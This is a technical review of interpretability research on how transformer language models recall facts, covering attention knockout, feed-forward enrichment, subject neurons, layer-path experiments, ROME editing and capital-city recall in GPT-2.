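Geva and colleagues used attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions, to find the layers in which information about France reaches the last position in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. From this and several other experiments, they derived a three-step account of factual recall. First, early feed-forward layers add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Then information about the relation reaches the last position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the answer from the subject's vector. Strong evidence supports this account of how facts about France reach the end of the prompt, but it explains less well why the model answers Paris and not Lyon.

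### Cutting the links to the last position

An attention head computes a score for every position it can attend to, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights. Geva and colleagues blocked a link by setting its score to minus infinity in all the heads of a layer, which makes its weight exactly zero. The other weights still have to sum to one, so they grow. If a head at "is" gave "capital" a weight of 0.2, "France" 0.3 and "is" itself 0.5, blocking "France" would raise the other two to about 0.29 and 0.71.

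The researchers blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at a time, because information blocked in one layer might get through in the next. They used windows of 9 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J. They tested GPT-2 XL on 1,209 CounterFact prompts and GPT-J on 1,199, and each model completed all of its prompts correctly. For each window, they recorded the relative change in the answer's probability.

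Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered this probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%. This second effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

Several checks support the main result, but they also change its size:

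- Blocking the first token of a prompt does substantial damage whatever that token is. When the researchers left it open, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other tokens shrank from about 20% to under 5%.
- In GPT-2 XL, the answer usually survived if the last position could still attend to the last subject token but to no other part of the name. If it could attend only to a different part of the name, the probability typically fell by 50 to 100%.
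- The order of the two peaks was the same for windows of up to 21 layers. With a window of one layer, blocking the relation's tokens in GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect, possibly because several layers transfer that information.

A knockout can also miss earlier transfers. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the word "in" can take up information about the Space Needle in an early layer and pass it to the last position later, even if that position can no longer attend to the name. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and say that windows reduce it.

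The order is less clear in some multilingual models. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, repeated the knockouts in XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. Information from the subject again mattered most in the later layers. But in XGLM the other tokens remained important to the end, and in EuroLLM and mT5 their effect peaked once early and once late. The researchers concluded that they could not determine the path of the relation's information from knockouts alone.

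### Counting words related to the subject

Geva and colleagues next examined what the vector at the last subject token contains by the time the last position draws on it. They applied the output map to this vector, as in the logit lens, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the former Indonesian president Sukarno, the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Indonesia", "Jakarta", "government" and "Palace".

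To measure this across many subjects, they built a list of related words for each one. They retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with the subject's name as the search query, kept those that contained the name in their text or title, and split them into tokens. After they removed duplicates, very short tokens and common words such as "the", about 1,150 tokens per subject remained for GPT-2 XL. The attributes rate is then

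attributes rate = number of the top 50 tokens that are on the subject's list ÷ 50

Tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would score about 2%. The average of the subject's initial token vectors scored 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both models, well above the rate at the other positions tested.

The researchers then set either the feed-forward or the attention outputs of ten consecutive layers at that token to zero and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing early feed-forward outputs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Feed-forward layers are therefore the main source of these related words, although the result does not show how they build up the vector layer by layer.

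The attributes rate does not measure whether the right answer scores higher than a rival. Suppose the top 50 tokens for France include "Paris", "Lyon" and "French", all of which are on the list of related words. Swapping the scores of "Paris" and "Lyon" would leave the rate unchanged, and removing "Paris" from the top 50 would lower it by at most 2 percentage points. "Rome" might even count as a related word, since some paragraphs about France mention it.

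The top tokens for Sukarno show that this is a practical problem. Besides "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", they include "Thailand" and "Bangkok", the wrong country and its capital. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, they include his former teams, the Oilers and the Canucks, but also the Islanders and the Leafs, which he didn't play for.

A later version of the measure, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), counts a token if its vector is close enough to a listed word's vector, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. This allows for differences in wording but still does not compare the answer with a rival answer.

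The readout can also miss information that helps distinguish rival answers. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) point out in *InversionView* that projecting a vector onto the vocabulary produces only individual tokens. The vector at "France" could encode that Paris is the seat of government and Lyon is not, but no single token expresses this.

### Extraction at the last position

Geva and colleagues applied the output map to each attention layer's output at the last position to find where the answer first appears there. They called it an extraction event when the top token matched the model's eventual answer. They ran the same test on feed-forward outputs, and repeated the attention test with some links blocked.

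| Output tested | Blocked links from the last position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention | To the subject's tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention | To all other tokens, including itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention | To all but the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Feed-forward | None | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Each percentage is the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer. The claim that attention heads extract the answer in about 70% of predictions is based on the attention figures with no links blocked. These events occur in the same upper layers where blocking attention to the subject harms predictions most.

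Unlike the attributes rate, an extraction event depends on how the answer ranks against its rivals. If "Paris" is the top token, the layer's output favours it over "Rome", "Lyon" and "French". But the event doesn't show how large the lead is, or whether the model's final answer depends on it. The test also misses layers that help to separate rivals without ranking the answer first. For example, a layer that raised "Paris" well above "Rome" but raised "French" even higher would not count.

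For each extraction event, the researchers also recorded the answer's rank in the vector at the last subject token. It averaged 999.5 in GPT-2 XL, so the attention layer was not simply copying the top token. This average does not show where closely related answers ranked. If Paris ranked 1,000th, for example, Lyon could have ranked above or below it.

Extraction also depended on the earlier enrichment. When the researchers replaced the subject's vectors entering later attention layers of GPT-2 XL with those from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same at other positions had a weaker effect.

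Attributing the extraction to individual heads is harder, because the test uses the summed output of all the heads in a layer. The answer can have the highest score in the sum even if it doesn't have the highest score in any single head's output. Geva and colleagues examined the heads' weights to see which output tokens each head would promote if it attended to a given input token. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that maps part of the subject's name to the answer. This is an approximation, since a head in the running model receives the enriched vector instead of the initial token vector.

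One of these heads, in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL, maps "Korean" to "Seoul", "Japanese" to "Tokyo" and "Norwegian" to "Oslo". Such a head could help distinguish the right country's capital from other capitals. But it also maps "Israel" to "Hebrew" and "Haiti" to "Haitian", so it does not consistently produce a capital rather than a language or nationality.

### Predictions without extraction by attention

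For 31.8% of the prompts, no attention layer in GPT-2 XL ranked the answer first. The paper reports that a feed-forward layer did so without any attention layer doing so in 10.2% of cases, but does not make clear whether this is a share of all prompts or only of those where a feed-forward layer ranked the answer first. Depending on the reading, no layer of either kind ranked the answer first for between 22% and 29% of all prompts. In those cases, several layers may have raised the answer's score without any of them ranking it first, which is how *Summing Up the Facts* describes recall in Pythia models.

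Fierro and colleagues found that feed-forward layers play a larger role in XGLM and EuroLLM. In most of the languages they tested, these layers extracted answers that no earlier attention layer had extracted, but attention dominated in English. How much attention heads matter in the third step therefore depends on the model and the language of the prompt.

### When the same route leads to a wrong answer

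In the knockout experiments, Geva and colleagues measured only the probability of the right answer. Suppose blocking "France" lowers the probability of Paris from 50% to 20%. The published measure would be a 60% drop, whatever happened to the probability of Rome. If Rome fell from 5% to 2%, Paris would still be ten times as probable as Rome, so the logit difference would not have changed. If Rome instead rose to 20%, the model would no longer favour Paris over Rome.

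In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". They blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classified an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors met this criterion.

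By definition, associated errors depend heavily on attention to the subject. But the researchers also disturbed the vectors at the subject's tokens and at the last position, a test that played no part in the classification. In this test, the layers that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated errors.

They then trained classifiers to distinguish correct answers from errors in Llama-3-8B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier that used the attention weights from the last position to the subject scored 0.92 for errors not associated with the subject, but only 0.58 for associated ones. One that used the final vector at the last position scored 0.69 for associated errors. Strong attention to the subject is therefore poor evidence that the model will choose the right answer over a wrong one associated with the same subject.

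Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, compared the right answer with its rivals directly. They used Llama-2 (the 7-billion-parameter chat version), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. For each prompt, they took the 100 tokens that the feed-forward layers favoured most at the last subject token. They then calculated how much each attention layer's output at the last position raised the right answer relative to the average of these other tokens:

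advantage of the right answer = attention output · (u(answer) − average u of the other tokens)

This advantage was clear when the models answered correctly, but attention largely failed to produce it when they answered wrongly. In 77.9% of Llama-2's errors, 69.8% of Pythia's and 32.7% of GPT-J's, the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one feed-forward output at the subject. The researchers attribute these errors to the model failing to select the right answer, and the rest to missing knowledge about the subject.

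The threshold is easy to pass because the answer needs to pass it in only one layer. A token whose ranks were random and independent across Llama-2's 32 layers would pass about 27% of the time. The comparison is also with an average, so an attention layer could raise Paris above most words connected with France and still leave it level with Lyon.

Yu and colleagues also used an intervention to compare the right answer with the wrong one the model had given. They added noise to the subject, kept the cases where this made the model prefer the right answer, and swapped individual outputs between the original and noised runs. For the errors they attributed to selection, attention outputs at the last position in the upper layers had the largest effects on the relative probability of the two answers. This is more specific evidence that late attention helps separate competing answers, although noise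 can produce abnormal inputs.

### What selects Paris, and not "French" or Lyon

If the vector at "France" holds both "Paris" and "French", the relation has to determine which one the model outputs. Fierro and colleagues tested this in EuroLLM and XGLM by copying the last-position vector from "The capital of France is" into the run for "The language spoken in Germany is". In the middle layers, this tended to change the output to "Berlin". The copied vector carried "capital of" but not yet the country, so the later layers applied the relation to Germany. Copying the vector in later layers produced "Paris".

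Agarwal found a similar sequence when he changed both the relation and the country. Copying a vector from the prompt for the language of Japan into the prompt for the capital of France tended to produce "French" in the middle layers and "Japanese" in the late ones. In Llama-3-8B, copying at layer 14 made the model apply the new relation to the original subject in 79% of cases and never made it output the other prompt's answer. The relation at the last position can therefore select "French" or "Paris" from what the model knows about France.

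One way it does this is by changing which heads read the subject's vector. Niwa and colleagues found that, in the four models they tested with different years, changing the relation redistributed attention to the last subject token across heads much more than changing the year did. They then took the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation and removed what these heads brought from the last subject token. The model's top prediction changed in 52 to 67% of prompts, compared with 8 to 12% for other heads with similar contributions. They did not record whether the new top prediction was a close rival.

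None of these experiments compares Paris with Lyon. The nearest comparison is between Cristiano Ronaldo's clubs, which are also answers of the same kind linked to one subject. Niwa and colleagues took the information that attention brought directly from the year to the last position and added it to a run with a different year. For questions about sports teams, the response of the feed-forward layers at the last position restored 43 to 68% of the logit difference between the two years' answers. Across all the relations tested, it restored 37 to 49%, and at most 1% was restored when the researchers held those layers' outputs fixed. Feed-forward layers were therefore needed to turn the year information delivered by attention into a preference for one club.

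The year also affected the answer through the subject's vector, to a degree that depended on the relation. To measure this, the researchers let either the subject's tokens or the last position attend to the year, and compared how much each raised the right answer above an answer from another year. The subject's share of the effect was 64 to 75% for questions about which office a person held, but only 20 to 46% for questions about sports teams. The share may be different for "capital of", especially since the phrase can come before or after "France" in the prompt.

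## How the subject's last token comes to hold the answer

The vector at the last subject token carries many facts about the subject by the time late attention heads read it. Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward layers supply most of these facts, but their measure, the attributes rate, only counts words related to the subject and doesn't track any single fact. Other researchers have traced individual facts through the early layers, in some cases down to single neurons. They found that an answer usually builds up over several layers, and that a model can often reach the same answer through different layers.

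### Three sports and 1,500 athletes

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, studied how Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, recalls the sport an athlete plays. Their prompts gave an example about Tiger Woods and golf, then ended with text such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They kept the 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

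The three sports are answers of the same kind, so this task is more like choosing between Paris and Rome than most tests of factual recall are. The model also has to combine the parts of a name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but someone named Michael Duncan might not.

The Google DeepMind team worked backwards from the output. At the last position, they replaced each component's output, one at a time, with its output for an athlete in a different sport, and let the change affect only the final output map. Few components had much effect on the logit difference between the two sports. The most important were attention heads that mostly attended to the last token of the name. One head in layer 16 stood out because it both brought the sport to the last position and strengthened the same information at the name, where other heads then read it.

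When a head attends to a single position, it multiplies the vector there by a fixed matrix. The researchers combined the layer 16 head's matrix with the output vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" to get a linear readout, which scores each sport from the vector at the name and needs no additional training. They then applied the readout at different layers and removed parts of the network that came before it.

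| What the researchers kept | Layer of the readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, all components | 16 | 98% |
| Whole prompt, all components | 6 | About 90% |
| Name alone, no attention from layer 2 on | 15 | 94% |
| Name alone, no attention from layer 2 on | 6 | 85% |
| The same, also without feed-forward layer 1 | 15 | 90% |
| The same, also without feed-forward layer 1 | 6 | 81% |

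These results suggest that the model finds the sport in two stages. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the earlier parts of the name to its last token, and disabling either layer destroyed the model's ability to recall the sport. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined tokens into a vector from which a linear readout can recover the sport. For names of two tokens, the input to these feed-forward layers is close to a plain sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The model does this conversion even when the prompt contains only the name.

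The choice of layer 6 as the end point is partly arbitrary. Accuracy rose fairly steadily as the researchers included more layers, and they write that they could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15. They think the later feed-forward layers mostly strengthen an existing result. The sample may include some athletes only because the model guessed their sport correctly, although the 50% threshold makes this less likely.

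These figures for sports could be different for capitals. Hundreds of athletes share each sport, so a single direction for "baseball" works for all of them, while a direction for "Paris" as a capital applies only to France. Many country names are also single tokens, so the first stage has little to combine.

### Why the neurons resisted explanation

The researchers wanted to know how the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five lookup layers match names to sports. A single neuron that responds to a sum of name parts cannot do this reliably. Suppose a "basketball" neuron activates when a first-name score and a surname score add up to more than 1. If it activates for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the four scores add up to more than 2. The same four scores make up Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so the neuron must also activate for at least one of those names.

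The Google DeepMind researchers found several results that contradict the idea that many neurons each recognise certain combinations of names and add everything the model knows about those people in one step. Cutting the connections between the feed-forward layers harmed performance, especially those from layer 2, so the layers do not all work directly from the raw name. The researchers also set each neuron to its average activation, one at a time, and measured the effect on nine facts the model knew about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact generally did not matter for another.

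Neurons responded more strongly to a full name than its separate parts would predict. Among the neurons that feed the readout, typically only about 23% of this extra response came from the neuron's own nonlinear function. Earlier layers had already done much of the combining of the name's parts.

The team then considered a two-step process in which early layers scramble each name, so that "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" no longer have similar vectors, and later layers look up the scrambled versions. If this were all that happened, no linear readout could find the sport until the lookup began. But accuracy improved gradually across the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do. They did remove much of the names' additive structure, so a mixture of scrambling and lookup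 remains possible, but the researchers found this mixture very hard to test.

They did find one neuron, in layer 5, with a recognisable role. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Setting it to its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", and most of the lookup did not depend on neurons this easy to interpret.

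In a later post, Google DeepMind's researchers argue that this failure may reflect the task. Knowing one basketball player's team barely helps to predict another's. If a model has to memorise every case, there are no useful general concepts for its intermediate layers to represent. Listing a weight for each athlete can always describe a neuron exactly, but that list is just another lookup table. The argument is weaker where there are rules of thumb. For example, a surname may hint at a sport, and a few capitals, such as Mexico City, contain their country's name.

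### Neurons that respond to one subject

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found much simpler structure in another model. They searched for neurons that respond to one subject whatever the prompt asks about it. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other subjects, they recorded every feed-forward neuron at the last subject token in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". After adjusting for each neuron's usual activity, they ranked the neurons by

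stability = (average activation)² ÷ standard deviation of activation

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the subjects. To test whether these neurons affect recall, the researchers multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3. The model's recall score for facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 subjects, suppressing the top neuron harmed recall of that subject without generally disrupting the model.

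They also tested whether a neuron alone could supply the subject. In questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they gave "X" an average vector for all subjects and then activated the neuron for Obama. They used 109 questions for which the model's top five tokens included the right answer when the question contained the real name. Activating the right neuron put the answer in the top five for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for the wrong subject's neuron and 1.8% for the average vector alone.

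This is strong evidence that one neuron can give the model access to facts about a subject, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Multiplying an activation by −3 reverses the neuron's effect on the stream rather than just removing it. In the test with "X", the researchers also chose the best activation strength for each subject from a range of values, which they acknowledge can make the results look better.

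The effect was much weaker in most other models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and only 5 of those 40 could supply the subject when the researchers activated them. In OLMo-7B, 23 of the 37 that passed could do so. The results also seem hard to reconcile with the athletes study, in which different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia 2.8B may organise facts differently, and the two teams intervened on the neurons in different ways.

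Even in Qwen2.5-7B, these neurons appear to identify the subject rather than the answer. A neuron for Japan could help the model favour Tokyo over Paris, but not, by itself, Tokyo over Kyoto. Checking whether Tokyo ranks in the top five doesn't test whether the model favours it over Kyoto, since both cities could be there. Some neurons aren't even specific to one subject. For example, the top neuron for Madrid is also the top neuron for the football club Atlético de Madrid.

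### When the subject's vector stores the fact

In the lookup account, the weights of the feed-forward layers contain the fact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which the subject's vector already contains all the answers and the feed-forward layer only selects one. The vector for France would combine one part for its capital, another for its language and so on, and the words "capital of" would determine which part passes through.

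They prove that a transformer with one layer can answer questions about N subjects and R relations in this way if its vectors have

6 R log(N) + 1

dimensions. Squaring the number of subjects therefore only about doubles the length of the vectors. The table of token vectors still has to store something for each subject, so the facts have moved rather than disappeared. Small transformers trained on artificial facts learned a similar solution. When the researchers gave the subjects suitable new vectors, the unchanged feed-forward layer could answer questions about entirely new facts.

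In such a network, knocking out the feed-forward layer would destroy the answer even though that layer stores no facts. The researchers suggest that the same structure might appear at an intermediate layer in large language models, especially for names of several tokens. This would fit the athletes study, where the early layers create a vector that contains the sport before the request for it appears in the prompt.

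### Locking and isolating the subject's vectors

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) investigated which layers have to process a subject before a model can give the right answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly with a one-token answer.

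One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". Their "lock" operation takes the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a chosen layer and copies them into every later layer. The name's vectors then stop changing, while the rest of the prompt passes through the network as usual and the last position can still attend to the name. The earliest layer at which this still produces "German" is layer 9. Across facts, the earliest such layer averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen3, though some facts required layer 15 or 20.

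These averages mark the point after which the subject's vectors need no further processing. They do not prove that the vectors already favour German over other languages, because a vector that only identified Angela Merkel could also pass the test if later layers computed her language at the last position.

The "isolate" operation tests which earlier layers the model needs to process the subject's name. It uses a second prompt with a similar subject and a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The researchers feed Merkel's initial token vectors into a chosen layer, and the layers they skip receive the vectors from the Gates prompt instead. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

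The search skips as many layers as it can at each step. In the example, feeding Merkel's token vectors straight into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but feeding them into layer 4 still gives "German". The search therefore keeps layer 4, whose output can go straight into layer 8. It continues until the researchers can lock the latest output and still get the right answer. They call the layers it keeps a minimal path.

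They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer they had identified through locking. This produced a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen3. These paths were longer and ended much later.

| Average | Llama, primary path | Llama, alternative path | Qwen3, primary path | Qwen3, alternative path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
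| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Path length counts the initial token vectors as a step, and layers are numbered from 0, so the length of a path that skips no layers is its last layer's number plus two. Qwen3's primary paths skip two layers on average, so their average length and average last layer are both 7.97.

The paths support the view that recalling a fact requires several layers. They give weaker support to the paper's description of recall as non-contiguous, at least for Llama, where only 33.1% of primary paths skipped any layer, compared with 78.6% in Qwen3. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could join the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative path and still get the right answer.

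Models may need more layers to find more specific answers. In some cases, they needed fewer layers to find a continent than the location of a company's headquarters. But this is not a general rule, because the order of the relations differed between Llama and Qwen3, and between primary and alternative paths.

### What the end of a path contains

Hochman and colleagues next tested whether the model needs the vectors at the end of a path to produce the answer, and whether those vectors are enough without the earlier ones. The table shows the share of prompts for which the model no longer produced the right answer.

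| Intervention on the subject's vectors | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen3, primary | Qwen3, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the path, then switch to the other subject's vectors | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
| Use the path's final vectors in all later layers and the other subject's vectors before that | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Use the final vectors in the path's layers and all later layers | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
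| Use the final vectors in every layer | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

Switching to Bill Gates after the path almost always loses the answer, so the model must still use the subject's vectors in later layers. This fits the evidence that late attention heads extract the answer. But the final vectors alone are often not enough. In another test, 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen3's needed at least one layer on the path to pass information from the subject to later tokens. About 15% of all paths needed this as early as layer 0, which the researchers did not expect.

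Some of these failures may come from misleading rather than missing information. When earlier layers contain vectors for Bill Gates, later tokens can pick up "English" from them. When the skipped layers were filled with Merkel's vectors from the previous step of the path, path lengths barely changed, but the alternative paths ended later, at an average of layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen3. The number of layers a fact needs therefore seems more robust than their location.

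For names of several tokens, the researchers also tried to make the model write out the full name from vectors along the path. This worked at one or more points on only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen3's. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model first identifies the subject and then looks up its properties, unless the vectors identify the subject in a form that this test cannot decode.

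### Backup paths and self-repair

Hochman and colleagues connect the alternative paths to self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when an experimenter disables a component. Backup attention heads are one example. If whole layers can also compensate for one another, knocking them out one at a time could make each look unimportant.

However, the path experiments show only that later layers can process the subject when an experimenter sends its vectors there, not that the model repairs itself in this way. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use these layers for this purpose in normal runs, and that the alternative paths could be leftovers from training. Initial token vectors also never go directly into a middle layer in ordinary use.

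The search can also miss other combinations of layers, because it always takes the largest skip available and uses only two upper bounds for the end of the path. The researchers therefore regard the amount of redundancy they found as a lower bound.

### The best layer to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer that seems to store a fact is a good place to change it. For 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer's feed-forward outputs restored the right answer after noise disrupted it. They then edited the same facts at different layers with ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues that changes one matrix in a feed-forward layer so that the subject leads to a new answer. One edit was meant to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

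They measured the success of an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) ÷ (1 − P(new answer) before)

Tracing did not predict which edits would work. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect tended to have slightly lower rewrite scores, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

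One reason is that ROME worked at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still accounted for at most another 3.2%.

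The relationship was strongest when the researchers edited the model to answer correctly despite the noise that causal tracing adds to the subject, so part of the mismatch may come from the noise. However, they also found no useful relationship when they replaced causal tracing with a method that sets vectors to zero.

Their own explanation is that a change in one layer can override information that the model has built up over many others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Hochman and colleagues propose instead that an edit succeeds when it changes a step the computation needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. In the Merkel example, changing what layer 4 passes to layer 8 could change the answer even if layer 8 supplied the language. This explanation fits their paths, but they did not test it by editing facts.

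### How an edit can work in a layer that does not store the fact

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more detailed explanation, which starts from a problem with activation patching. Instead of replacing a whole vector, researchers sometimes replace only its component along one direction, in the hope of finding the direction that represents a fact. If d is a direction of length 1, copying this component from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run gives

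patched vector = Eiffel vector + (d · Colosseum vector − d · Eiffel vector) d

This can change the answer even when the layer plays no part in determining it. Suppose two numbers describe a layer's activity. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but the layer's output matrix multiplies it by zero. The second is 0 for both landmarks, although setting it to −1 would make the model answer "Rome". Copying both numbers from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and the model still answers "Paris".

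Now suppose the experimenter copies only the component along the diagonal direction, (1, 1) divided by √2. The formula turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), and the model answers "Rome". Through the patch, a difference that normally has no effect changes a number that normally stays the same. There are many opportunities for this in feed-forward layers. In GPT-2, these layers have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in neuron space have no effect on the output.

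Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 XL. Patching along them often changed one landmark's city to another's. When they removed the part of each direction that the output matrix ignores, the effect disappeared. Replacing all of the layer's neuron activity also had almost no effect on the logit difference between the two answers. A successful patch along one direction therefore doesn't by itself show that the layer normally distinguishes Paris from Rome.

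ROME makes a similar kind of change. It adds a product of two vectors to the layer's output matrix W:

W′ = W + a bᵀ

The layer then adds the vector a to its output in proportion to how well its neuron activity matches b. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated these edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by changing the activity along a single direction. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a connection that the model did not use before, which would explain why ROME works in so many layers.

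This account has direct support only in part of one model. Layers 20 to 35 lie above the feed-forward peak that Meng and colleagues found around layer 17, and the main results of Hase and colleagues come from GPT-J. Makelov and colleagues argue that suitable directions should exist in most feed-forward layers between two communicating components, but they did not test this in every model. Their explanation is compatible with that of Hochman and colleagues, since an edit might change a necessary step in one layer and create a new connection in another.

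### Whether one layer can hold one fact

Most facts can't sensibly be assigned to a single layer. In the Merkel example, the subject's vectors need no more processing at layer 9, but the model needs layer 4 to get them to that point, so neither layer is the only place where it stores "German". Successfully editing a layer is even weaker evidence that the fact is stored there, because the edit may create a new connection.

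A claim about a range of layers is easier to defend than a claim about a single layer, provided it specifies the model, the token position and the test. In Pythia 2.8B, for instance, a linear readout at the last token of an athlete's name becomes good at separating three sports over layers 2 to 6. The single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B come closest to an exception, but they give access to a whole subject rather than one fact about it.

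None of these experiments measured how much each layer adds to the lead of Paris over Rome, which would be the useful quantity for capitals. Hochman and colleagues came closest, because the right answer had to win while the skipped layers carried a subject with a different answer, but they recorded only whether it won. If five layers each added one point to that lead, all five would help to distinguish the two cities, and no single layer would be responsible.

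## Capital cities in GPT-2: attention heads or a late feed-forward layer

Three papers follow the recall of capital cities layer by layer in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and GPT-2 Small, which has 12. In both models, the logit lens first shows the country's name at the last position, and a late feed-forward layer then puts the capital ahead of it. The part of the feed-forward output that the researchers isolated is a vector that works for many countries, so it cannot distinguish one country's capital from another's. That distinction depends on information about the country, which attention heads bring to the last position.

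### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT-2 Medium one solved example followed by a new question. In one case, the prompt gave Mogadishu as the capital of Somalia, asked for the capital of Poland and ended with "A:". They applied the logit lens at the last position after every layer. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 (counting from 0) and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. Within layer 19, "Poland" was still the top word after the attention layer added its output, and "Warsaw" replaced it when the feed-forward layer added its own.

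Merullo and colleagues compare this to a function, get_capital(x). The model brings x, the country, to the last position and then applies the function. They found the same sequence on average in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.

The sequence did not appear for every relation. When the prompt asked for a country's official language, GPT-2 Medium was right 71.2% of the time, but the country's name hardly rose in the intermediate layers. The researchers conclude that the model processes only one-to-one relations this way, such as the relation between a country and its capital. A language like Spanish is shared by many countries. GPT-2 may therefore produce "Paris" and "French" by different routes, even though both answers are about France.

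Removing the late feed-forward layers, starting with the last, harmed the recall of capitals much more than it harmed a version of the task in which the prompt stated the answer. So the model needs these layers to recall a capital. But this result does not show whether the layers choose the city or only turn a country into its capital, since removing them would have the same effect in either case.

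### Moving the vector from Poland to China

To find out what layer 19 adds, Merullo and colleagues saved the feed-forward output that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and inserted it into runs on unrelated text. One prompt was "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", a repeating pattern that leads the model to predict "China" and doesn't mention capitals. When they replaced the feed-forward outputs at layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

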